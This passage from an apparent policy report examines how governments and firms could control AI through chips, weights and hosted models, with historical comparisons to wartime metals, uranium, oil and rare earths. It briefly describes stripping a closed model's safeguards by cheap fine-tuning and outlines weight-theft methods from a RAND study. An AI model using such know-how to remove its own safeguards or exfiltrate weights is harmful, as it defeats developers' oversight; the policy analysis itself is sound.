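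Hugging Face can delete a model or require people to identify themselves before downloading it. In June 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on abusive posts from an internet forum. People had already downloaded it more than a thousand times, and copies stayed available elsewhere. Alibaba's site ModelScope offers many of the same models as Hugging Face. GPUStack, for instance, published its compressed version of GLM-5.3 on both sites (GPUStack, *GLM-5.3-W4A8*). The French developer Mistral has released models through BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file to one another without a central site holding it.

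A hosting site can refuse to publish a model, or make a dangerous one harder to find, which may keep it from casual users. It cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and a determined user needs only one of them. Nvidia has a commercial reason not to restrict much, since people who download a model need chips to run it.

Cloud companies are a better place to apply controls, because many users of open models pay someone else to run them. A government could forbid the large clouds to run a particular model, or require them to put filters around it. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Developers can also use licences to restrict how their models are used. Kimi K3's licence has a clause for companies that sell access to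 the model, and GLM-5.3 has a custom licence in place of its predecessor's very permissive one. Licences may influence companies that have a reputation and assets to lose, but they won't deter a criminal with a private copy.

Further training can remove the safeguards of closed models as well as open ones. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by training it on ten examples through OpenAI's own customisation service, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI could respond by checking the training examples or closing the service, but Moonshot has no such option with its open model, Kimi K3.

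### Stolen weights

A thief who copied the weights of a closed model would avoid the lag. The thief could run the model on rented chips without the developer's filters, and the developer might not find out.

Most of the known cases are leaks. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted them on an internet forum. Meta had some copies taken down, but others kept circulating. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked the weights of a model that Mistral had shared with a few companies for early use.

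In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying files about Google's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese companies. The case shows that an employee can remove closely guarded material, though the files were not model weights.

A 2024 RAND study of how to secure weights listed 38 methods of attack, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. It concluded that no company could yet reliably stop the most capable states if they made stealing a model a priority. A developer can make theft harder by limiting how many people and machines can read the weights, and by restricting how much data can leave over the network, though the second measure wouldn't stop someone from stealing a disk. If only 10 megabits per second could get out unnoticed, a file as large as Kimi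 K3's would take two weeks to copy, which would give the developer time to detect the theft.

Theft matters most because it weakens the developer's ability to recall a model. If a foreign intelligence service had held a copy of Fable 5, the shutdown of June 2026 would have ended everyone's access except that service's.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained a small version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed simple instructions about as well as the OpenAI model, though only in an informal test.

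Companies have since accused competitors of distillation on a much larger scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, and the company had an interest in making the accusation because it competes with all three developers and wanted tighter export controls.

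Even if the figures are right, distillation replaces only part of a developer's work. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, all 16 million would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. The copying developer still has to do its own pre-training, with its own chips. Distillation saves it much of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like, especially for long tasks such as programming.

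Distillation also transfers only the abilities that appear in the stronger model's answers. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. That would make sense if the closed models refused to write attacks, leaving few examples to learn from. But other explanations are possible, such as a lack of suitable training tasks at Moonshot.

Developers can block suspicious accounts, limit how much of a model's reasoning they display and verify who their customers are. These measures work against future copying, but someone who has already trained a model on the answers from a developer's model keeps it even if the developer closes their account.

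### Training without one large site

Training a new model takes far more chips than running one, so someone shut out of the large data centres might try to join many small sites together. Frontier developers already train across several sites, as Google did for its first Gemini models in 2023 and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. But they used large data centres with well-known owners and fast private connections, so a government or cloud company that wanted to stop such a run would know where to find it.

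Training over the ordinary internet is harder to stop, but its scale has so far been much smaller. In November 2024 the startup Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), trained on 1 trillion tokens with up to 112 H100 GPUs on three continents. In March 2026 another group reported Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who joined over the internet.

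A common estimate of the computation in a training run is six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10^22 operations and Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, is 5 × 10^26, about a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. Computation grew eightfold in the 16 months between the two internet runs, or a little under fivefold a year. Frontier training runs have been growing at roughly the same rate, so this thin evidence suggests that the gap is not closing.

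Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips better, because each site can run its own copy of the model on tasks and send back only the results. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in May 2025. A group with little compute would therefore do better to download an open-weight model and improve it than to train one from scratch. Cursor took a similar approach when it built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, although it had ordinary access to chips.

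### How quickly better methods wear down a compute limit

Someone who is held to a small amount of compute can also wait for better methods. Suppose a model takes *C* operations to train today, and the amount needed falls by a factor of *a* each year. After *t* years it takes *C*/*a*^*t*. A developer limited to a fraction *r* of *C* can train an equally capable model when *C*/*a*^*t* = *rC*, which gives

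*t* = ln(1/*r*) / ln *a*

With a tenth of the compute and *a* = 3, the developer catches up after ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (*a*) | Limited to 1/10 | Limited to 1/100 | Limited to 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.9 years | 7.8 years | 11.8 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

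Nobody knows *a* precisely. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes *a* about 2.8. Their 95% interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, puts *a* between 1.8 and 5.3. The estimates Barnett collected go as high as 60. Estimates differ partly because some researchers measure only pre-training, while others include post-training and ways of getting good answers from a finished model with less compute.

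The formula also assumes that the limited developer benefits fully from new methods. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the improvement since 2012 came from methods that help large models far more than small ones, so a developer with little compute may face a lower *a*. Its *a* may also be lower if frontier developers keep their methods secret. But a developer whose compute grows catches up sooner. If its compute doubles every year, the yearly factor becomes 2*a*, and with *a* = 3 the wait falls from 2.1 years to 1.3.

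Recent open-weight models have caught up faster than any of these values would imply. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, and that Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, took 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a difference within the margin of error. Efficiency alone could explain this only if *a* were well over 100. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and may be too high. Moonshot may also have learned from the outputs of closed models, as Anthropic alleges, and open models may do better on public tests than in ordinary use. Still, a developer that can see what others have achieved evidently needs less compute to match it than the first developer needed.

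Kimi K2.5 also poses a difficulty for laws that rely on training compute, because it falls below the 10^25 operations at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing such risk, but it has to make a case for each one.

Sastry and colleagues reply that frontier models keep improving too. The strength of this reply depends on whether defenders use their head start with better models to repair software, detect attacks and develop treatments. The head start is more useful for protecting software, which its makers can update within weeks, than for defending against biological weapons, because a vaccine may take years even with good models.

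The other reply is that running a model at scale still takes many chips. At 7 copies per chip, a million copies of GLM-5.3 would need about 143,000 B300s, which draw around 200 megawatts before cooling, and a cluster that size would be hard to hide. At 138 copies per chip, the same million would need only about 7,200 chips and 10 megawatts, as much as a small industrial site. Gomes cites Stanford University figures showing that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Chip limits may therefore keep a hostile group from running a million good agents for some years, but they will not stop it from running a few hundred.

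### How using the leverage drives others to leave

A customer who expects to keep access has little reason to pay for a substitute. Suppose a country would lose $10 billion if an American company or agency cut it off from AI models, and its government puts the chance of this at 1% a year. A substitute is then worth about $100 million a year, so the government would not rent 10,000 H200s for about $427 million at Spheron's price. If it then sees allies lose access overnight and raises its estimate to 5%, the substitute is worth $500 million a year, and renting the chips makes sense. The loss and probabilities are invented, but they show how a single cut-off can change the decision for countries it barely harmed.

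In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 affected many more people. The following month, Kimi K3 offered customers outside the United States a near-frontier model that no foreign government could switch off. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue.

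Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that the British government should not follow if the United States tightens its restrictions on Chinese AI, because a ban on Chinese open-weight models would most hurt British startups that cannot afford the leading American ones. It cites an estimate by the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. If that is even roughly right, an American attempt to restrict these models would need help from allies whose own companies it would hurt.

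Gomes argues more broadly that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards unsupervised use. Part of his evidence is a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey shows that people evade bans, but not that doing so makes them more dangerous, since most of these employees were presumably using ordinary chatbots for ordinary work. His argument is more convincing for governments and companies that want reliable service than for criminals, who would avoid a supervised alternative anyway.

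Several governments have also built or ordered their own compute. The shutdown strengthened the case for these programmes, but most of them began before June 2026.

| Programme | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany, partly funded by the EU | About 24,000 | Opened in 2025 |
| Alps, Switzerland | About 10,750 | Opened in 2024 |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 | Fully open in 2025 |
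| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000, of several types | Secured by late 2025 |
| South Korea's plan with Nvidia, shared with private companies | Over 260,000 | Announced in 2025 |
| EU "gigafactories" | About 100,000 at each of up to five sites | Planned |

The first four programmes have about 78,000 chips in total. Even if every chip were as fast as an H100, they would provide less than half a percent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and about a quarter of the compute in Colossus 1. Scientists also use JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI for other research, such as climate modelling.

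Competing at the frontier takes more compute than this, as well as experience and investment in post-training. In September 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on Alps with 15 trillion tokens. By the rule above, this took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. Yet Apertus was far behind the best open models of the time. Its makers used only data they considered lawful and published their methods in full, which makes it useful to other researchers, but they lacked Moonshot's experience and large investment in post-training.

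The same machines are much more useful for running models that somebody else has trained. If 32 chips can run Kimi K3, as Hyperstack found with H100s, Isambard-AI could hold about 170 copies of the model. If each copy handled 32 requests at a time, Isambard-AI could serve over 5,000 people or agents at once. That could keep essential government services going through a cut-off, though it would not replace commercial AI for a country of nearly 70 million people. A government that prepares in this way accepts a somewhat worse model because nobody abroad can withdraw it.

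A country with its own compute is still subject to some American leverage. Nvidia supplies the chips in JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI, and would supply those in the South Korean plan, so the United States could restrict the sale of replacements and additional chips. A country that switches from Claude to Kimi K3 on its own Nvidia chips also relies on Moonshot for the next version, which Moonshot may decide not to publish.

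## What past control over strategic production achieved

Five attempts to control strategic production between 1942 and 2026 used ration tickets, bombs, bulk purchases, production cuts and export licences. How long each attempt lasted was only weakly related to the share of supply it covered.

### American metals in the Second World War

The American armed forces' programmes for 1942 came to about $60 billion, but the country could produce only an estimated $40 billion, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of the US government's history of its wartime administration. The government at first managed the shortage by giving each contract a priority rating based on its importance. Manufacturers had to fill A-1 orders before A-2 orders.

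The ratings soon lost their meaning. Officials did not want to be blamed for late projects, so they rated almost everything A-1, and contractors gave the same rating to the orders they placed with their own suppliers. The government split A-1 into ten levels in November 1941 and later added higher ones. But the ratings only ranked orders and did not limit their total. If a mill could make 100 tons of steel and had A-1 orders for 150, it could not use the ratings to decide which 50 to leave out. Some shipyards held steel that they could not use for 18 months, while the builders of escort ships needed it at once.

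The War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of the war economy, tried to allot materials directly to about 10,000 companies but did not have the staff to make so many detailed decisions. In November 1942 it announced a simpler system, the Controlled Materials Plan, which covered only steel, copper and aluminium. The plan left most of the detail to the agencies that placed the orders, such as the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission. There were seven of these agencies at first, and the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counted fourteen in August 1943.

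When the Navy wanted landing craft under the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), the shipyard first drew up a bill of materials listing all the metal needed for one craft, including what would end up as scrap. The shipyard could also be required to state how many months before completion it needed each metal. The Navy multiplied these amounts by the number of craft it wanted, added the metal for its other programmes and sent the total to the Board. A Board committee compared all the agencies' claims with what the mills could produce, and gave each agency an allotment for the next quarter. If the Navy got less than it had asked for, it chose for itself which programmes to cut.

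The Navy then divided its allotment among its contractors. To use invented tonnages, it might give the shipyard 5,000 tons of steel, along with a number that worked like a ration ticket. The shipyard would keep 4,700 tons and pass 300 to the bow ramp maker, which would pass 20 to the hinge maker. Each company put the number on its order to a steel mill, and the mills reported their shipments to the Board. Anyone who cheated risked a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Companies that made standard products for many customers got their allotments directly from the Board.

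The agencies responded by asking for too much. For the last quarter of 1943 they requested 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply, and the Board allotted them 16.9 million. The plan also did not prevent shortages of parts. A shipyard could have all the steel it needed and still wait for valves or motors, so from February 1943 the Board had to schedule the production of critical parts separately.

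The plan became compulsory in July 1943 and lasted until the end of the war. Many historians have credited it with the enormous growth in American weapons production. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) argues that it came too late for that, because monthly output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak by then. The paper also found that the agencies passed on only 93% of their carbon steel allotments to contractors in the third quarter of 1943. They would have been unlikely to leave allotments unused if steel had been really scarce. The plan may have had some effect before July 1943, since the armed forces knew from November 1942 that they would have to fit their programmes to the available metal. But it is better evidence that a government can run such a system than that the system raised production.

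### German ball bearings and German oil

Almost every engine, vehicle and aircraft needs ball bearings, and in 1943 about half of Germany's came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), 200 American bombers attacked the plants on 17 August and damaged them severely. In September the plants produced 35% of their pre-raid output. If the other German plants kept up their output, Germany's total bearing output fell by about a third.

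The American air force lost 36 aircraft attacking Schweinfurt in August. It returned on 14 October with 228 aircraft and lost 62. It could not sustain such losses on flights beyond the range of its fighter escorts, so it did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

Germany used the time to put one official in charge of bearings, with first claim on workers and materials, and to begin moving production to scattered sites. The move was easier because the bombs had damaged the buildings much more than the machines inside. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearings, and manufacturers drew on large stocks. Neutral Sweden supplied roughly a tenth of Germany's bearings. By the autumn of 1944 production was back to its earlier level, despite further raids.

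The survey's investigators examined company records and questioned German officials after the war, and found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the survey's directors, later described attacks on such targets as "sadly useless" in an article for Outlook India. But Albert Speer, who had run German arms production, wrote in his memoirs that continuous attacks on all the bearing plants at once would have brought arms production to a standstill within four months. Nobody can test that claim, but it is consistent with what happened to German oil.

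In May 1944 the Allies began bombing Germany's synthetic oil plants, which supplied all of its aviation fuel. Their output of that fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Germany again appointed one official to organise repairs and gave him as many as 350,000 workers. They often had a plant partly running again within days, but the bombers came back. Leuna, the largest plant, was attacked 22 times and averaged 9% of its capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

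The oil plants were huge and complicated, so Germany could not easily divide them among small workshops. It also had little oil in reserve, and its stocks were practically gone after six months. In early 1945 the Soviet army overran 1,200 German tanks that had no fuel. Part of the difference between the oil and bearing attacks is that the Allies had more bombers and better fighter escorts by 1944. With the same force, they might have done much more damage to the bearing industry.

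### Uranium after 1944

In 1944 the United States and Britain set up an agency, the Combined Development Trust, to buy control of the world's uranium. The following year it obtained exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, according to the Nuclear Museum. It also tried to control uranium in Portugal and thorium in Brazil and India. Thorium was another possible source of bomb material.

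General Leslie Groves, who directed the American atomic bomb project, chaired the Trust. In a letter to Secretary of War Robert Patterson on 3 December 1945, he put the Trust's share at 97% of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. But he estimated that the Trust's countries held only 35% of the large low-grade deposits that someone might develop over the next ten years or more if cost did not matter. The Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest. He thought the Soviet Union probably could not use its own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

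When Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet Union had no significant uranium mining and had found no promising deposits, according to Physics Today. In December 1945, Groves told American, British and Canadian officials that there was still no evidence of high-grade Soviet deposits, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*. But the Red Army had occupied the Czech uranium mines at Jáchymov in August 1945, the Historical Association notes, and Soviet scientists had found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany. A letter from Groves assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium to be practical, so the Soviet Union had roughly enough to begin.

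The Soviet Union then opened or expanded mines in East Germany and Central Asia, often with forced labour. It tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, less than four years after Groves's letter. The CIA had considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Steury, in *Dissecting Soviet Analysis, 1946-50*, says this error was the most prominent complaint against the CIA's analysis office when the agency abolished it in 1950.

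The Trust probably slowed the Soviet project somewhat. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, reportedly said the uranium from Germany had saved about a year, which suggests ore was holding the project back at first. But the Trust's 97% share was of existing mines, and a determined government needed only a small amount of ore from new ones.

### The plans for international ownership

The American government also considered placing atomic production under international ownership. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own or control all uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could produce material for a bomb. Countries could still do less dangerous work, such as medical research, under licence.

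The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspection alone would not be enough, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, and an inspector would have to judge what the owner intended. If only an international authority could run such plants, any national plant would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the ones on its territory would still need perhaps a year to make bombs, giving other countries time to respond.

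In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who had run American war production in the First World War, presented a stricter version to the United Nations. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as the new system took effect.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and set up controls afterwards. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and handed over its mines while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet Union also expected the United States and its allies to have a majority in the authority. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could check what the Soviet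 Union was building.

At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Baruch's position on the veto made agreement harder, but a milder plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he would have had to stop it while the Americans kept their bombs.

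### The oil embargo of 1973

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers announced that they would cut production every month until Israel withdrew from the territory it had occupied in 1967. They also stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands, which they regarded as Israel's supporters. Arab countries were then producing about 20.8 million barrels a day, 41% of the oil available outside the communist countries.

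By December 1973, Arab oil producers had cut their output by about 5 million barrels a day. Other producers made up about 0.6 million of that, so the net loss was 4.4 million, or about 9% of the earlier supply. The official price of Saudi oil rose from about $3 a barrel at the start of October to $11.65 in January 1974. The production cut does not explain the whole increase. Demand had been growing fast, frightened buyers bid for extra oil, and the exporting governments set the official price themselves. The price stayed high after the cuts ended.

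The embargo against particular countries was much less effective than the general cut in production. The international oil companies sent Arab oil to countries that could still receive it, and diverted oil from Iran, Venezuela and elsewhere to the United States and the Netherlands. The shortage therefore spread fairly evenly among importers. Americans waited in long queues for petrol partly because their government limited prices and controlled how companies distributed fuel.

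The Arab producers won some political concessions. In November the European Community and Japan issued statements more favourable to the Arab position, and the United States worked hard to negotiate a partial Israeli withdrawal in Egypt. Israel did not return to its 1967 borders. Most of the producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974, after five months.

Importers took much longer to adjust. In 1974 they founded the International Energy Agency, whose members agreed to hold emergency stocks, and France began a large programme of nuclear power stations. In 1975 Congress set fuel economy standards for cars. Oil companies developed fields in Alaska and the North Sea that high prices had made profitable. American power companies switched to other fuels, and oil's share of their electricity fell from about 17% in 1973 to 4% in 1985.

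A second price shock after the Iranian revolution of 1979 sped up these changes. By 1985 OPEC, the wider group of oil exporters that included most of the Arab producers, was selling little more than half as much oil as in 1973. The following year the price dropped by about half. The exporters had charged high prices for about twelve years, but they had lost much of their market.

### China's rare-earth controls

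Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers use several of them to make strong magnets for electric motors, missiles and many other products. In 2025 China mined about 70% of the world's supply, refined about 90% and made about 90% of the magnets. The trade is small in money terms, with American imports of rare-earth metals and compounds worth about $170 million in 2024.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced large new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Officials issued the licences slowly. In May, Chinese magnet exports were 74% lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago car factory for a week. Manufacturers had kept only small stocks, and a motor designed around one kind of magnet often does not work with another.

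The United States responded in late May with new restrictions on exports to China, including chip design software and jet engine parts. In June the two governments agreed that China would speed up the licences and the United States would lift those restrictions. By then China had won lower tariffs, which it might have obtained anyway, but little else, because the restrictions being lifted were only a few weeks old.

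China gained more from its control of rare earths in the autumn of 2025. On 9 October it announced controls on five more rare earths and on the equipment used to process them. Foreign companies would also need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the products' value. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and China agreed to suspend the October rules until 10 November 2026. In return the United States lowered its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

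The United States had usually refused to bargain over export controls that it justified on national security grounds, so the suspension was a substantial concession. China kept the April controls. Each government had suspended its newest rules for only a year, so each could threaten to bring them back.

Other countries have tried to reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths before. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China held back shipments to Japan. Japan then invested in the Australian mining company Lynas and, over more than a decade, reduced China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60%. The American company Molycorp reopened a mine in California, but rare-earth prices soon collapsed, and the company went bankrupt in 2015. A supplier with most of the market can sometimes keep control by letting the price fall.

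In July 2025 the American government tried to prevent a repeat. It bought a stake in MP Materials, which now owns the California mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years, at nearly twice the market price then. MP Materials plans to open a large new magnet factory in 2028. In February 2026 Trump also announced a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals. The stockpile could help within a year or two, but refineries for the scarcest rare earths will take longer, so China's leverage will probably last for much of the decade.

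### What made control last

The table compares these cases, with German oil as a sixth because it went so differently from the bearings.

| Good | Share controlled or attacked | Who enforced it | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| American metals | Nearly all of three metals | One agency, with legal powers | About two years, until the war ended |
| German ball bearings | About half | American and British bombers | About a year, with little effect |
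| German aviation fuel | Nearly all | American and British bombers | About a year, until the war ended |
| Uranium | 97% of existing output | Two governments, by buying ore | Less than four years |
| Arab oil | 41% outside communist countries | Several governments | Five months; high prices lasted about twelve years |
| Rare earths | 70% of mining, 90% of refining | One government | Since April 2025 |

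**Small stocks and slow substitutes.** A shortage begins when stocks run out and ends when users have replaced the lost supply. Suppose users lose a fraction *f* of their supply and have stocks equal to *S* months of normal use. If they keep using the normal amount, the stocks last *S*/*f* months. If replacing the lost supply takes *T* months, the shortage lasts *T* − *S*/*f* months.

A country that lost a third of its ball bearing supply and had four months of stocks could cover the shortfall for a year. If its factories recovered in that time, as Germany's did, it would never run short. A carmaker that lost three quarters of its magnet supply and had two months of stocks would run short in under three months. If a new magnet factory took three years to build, the shortage would last about 33 months. The stock figures are invented, but they show why economists who study strategic goods pay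 more attention to substitutes than to how essential a good appears.

How much users need also matters. Germany's army needed a constant supply of fuel, so it suffered as soon as most of that supply stopped. The Soviet Union needed uranium only for a first reactor and a few bombs, so a tiny share of the world's ore was enough.

Allied pilots could find the Leuna plant and photograph the repairs, so they knew when to attack again. The bearing workshops that Germany had scattered among many towns were much harder to find. The United States did not know how much uranium the Soviet Union was mining, and learned that its controls had failed only when it detected radioactive dust from the 1949 Soviet test.

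**Some controls had a single enforcer.** The War Production Board could settle disputes between the Army and the Navy because both needed its allotments. China's government could tighten or loosen its licences without asking a partner. The Arab producers had to agree among themselves, and other exporters were free to sell more. Even the United States and Britain had conflicting interests in uranium. They had agreed to send all of the Trust's wartime ore to the American bomb project, and the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* records the British members' concern that this would leave their country with no reserve.

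A single enforcer may still stop if its losses are too heavy. The American air force paused its raids on Schweinfurt because it was losing more than a quarter of its bombers in a day, and the bearing industry recovered during the pause.

American manufacturers also had much less reason to escape control than the Soviet Union, the oil importers and the buyers of rare earths did. They had to accept limits on their metal, but the allotment number helped them get the metal they were allowed. The others got nothing in return for depending on someone else's supply, so they spent heavily to find their own.

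## How leverage over AI resembles and differs from control over strategic production

Past attempts to control strategic production concerned metal, oil, uranium and machine parts. AI depends on chips, model weights and hosted models, which the supplier runs and customers use over a network. Two theories of international politics help compare these with the older goods.

### What makes a good strategic

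Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, give governments a test for deciding which goods need attention at the highest level. The test multiplies three factors:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is how much a good adds to a country's wealth or military power. An externality is a gain or loss that companies and individual military services ignore in their decisions, such as the damage to a whole country if its factories all rely on one foreign supplier that stops selling. Nationalization is how far the gain or loss falls on one country and not on its rivals. The term does not refer to state ownership here.

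Because the factors multiply, the result is zero if any of them is zero. Every army needs machine guns, but nearly any country can make or buy them, so the externality is negligible. Losing the ozone layer would be a disaster that no company has much reason to prevent, but it would harm rival countries too, so nationalization is zero.

Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality. Experience and large scale can keep newcomers out of an industry such as jet engines. A technology such as the railway can benefit the whole economy by far more than its builders earn. And a country can depend on a few suppliers for something it cannot quickly replace. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. A British blockade cut off the supply, and Germany could keep fighting largely because its chemists had learned to make nitrates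 from air.

Chips, like oil, have all three kinds of externality: TSMC's and ASML's experience is hard to reproduce, chips improve almost every other industry, and buyers have few alternatives. Governments can also direct chips to friendly countries, so a country and its allies can keep much of the benefit for themselves.

Secret weights are strategic too, because they give the developer's country an advantage. Publishing them leaves the model as important as before but removes nearly all of that advantage, since rival countries can run the same file. Ding and Dafoe also distinguish between goods that a country must keep buying and finished technologies, such as nuclear weapons, that it doesn't need to keep buying. A downloaded model is also a finished technology, although it becomes outdated much faster than a nuclear weapon.

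Customers of a hosted model must keep buying inference because they cannot stockpile answers to questions they have not yet asked. An oil importer, by contrast, can store a few months' supply. A country that relies on foreign hosted models is therefore more exposed to a sudden cutoff than an oil importer, unless it has a substitute ready.

The formula also helps explain why governments may neglect safety. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the harm would spread to rival countries too, so preventing it scores low on nationalization. A government that follows strategic reasoning will use its control of chips mainly to stay ahead of rivals, as the United States has done with export controls on China. It may also use that control for safety, but it needs a different reason.

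A country that uses this leverage can also lose some of its advantage. American companies had about half the market for chipmaking equipment when Ding and Dafoe warned that if those companies lost Chinese sales, European and Japanese competitors could gain the revenue and experience. This is one reason the United States has wanted its allies to adopt matching rules.

### Seeing and cutting off

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) studies networks that carry money and information across borders. Such networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where most others already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the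 result as a bargaining advantage over everyone else in the network.

Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and about 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries by 2016. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions that the United States had sought.

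A state needs suitable laws and agencies as well as authority over the hub. In 2019 the United States could compel American internet companies to hand over foreigners' data, but it had no comparable means of making them cut off other countries.

In AI, different companies hold the two powers in different degrees.

| Company | What it can see | What it can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, TSMC and Nvidia | Orders, and sometimes the location of chips | New machines and chips; servicing, in ASML's case |
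| Cloud companies | Customers, hours of use, power and data traffic | Access to installed chips |
| Developers of hosted models | Requests, answers and use of tools | One account or the whole model |
| Hugging Face | Downloads from its site | Further downloads from its site |

Only the developers of hosted models can both see what a user is doing and stop that user without affecting others. Chip makers can refuse to sell to a buyer, but they can't block particular uses of their chips because they see little of what customers do with them.

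In June 2026, the US government could cut off Fable 5's users but could not monitor them, so it relied on Amazon to report the jailbreak. This was almost the reverse of what Farrell and Newman found for the internet.

Hosted models also lack much of what makes SWIFT hard to leave. A bank gains little by switching to another messaging system alone, because the banks it pays are still on SWIFT, but a law firm can switch from Claude to another model without its answers getting worse just because other firms stayed. When several models are good enough for a task, the market is more like the oil market, which Farrell and Newman cite as an example of one with no single point of control. Chip manufacturing does have hubs, but they come mainly from scale and experience. Nvidia also benefits from a network effect, since programmers write for its chips partly because so many others do.

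Farrell and Newman expected states that feared being cut off to look for ways to reduce their dependence. They noted that China began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips after the United States moved to exclude ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from its supply chains in 2018. The first American controls on AI chips came four years later.

### Chips, weights and hosted models beside older goods

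The table compares the parts of AI supply with oil and with enrichment plants, which raise the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

| | AI chips | Weights | Hosted model | Oil | Enrichment plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
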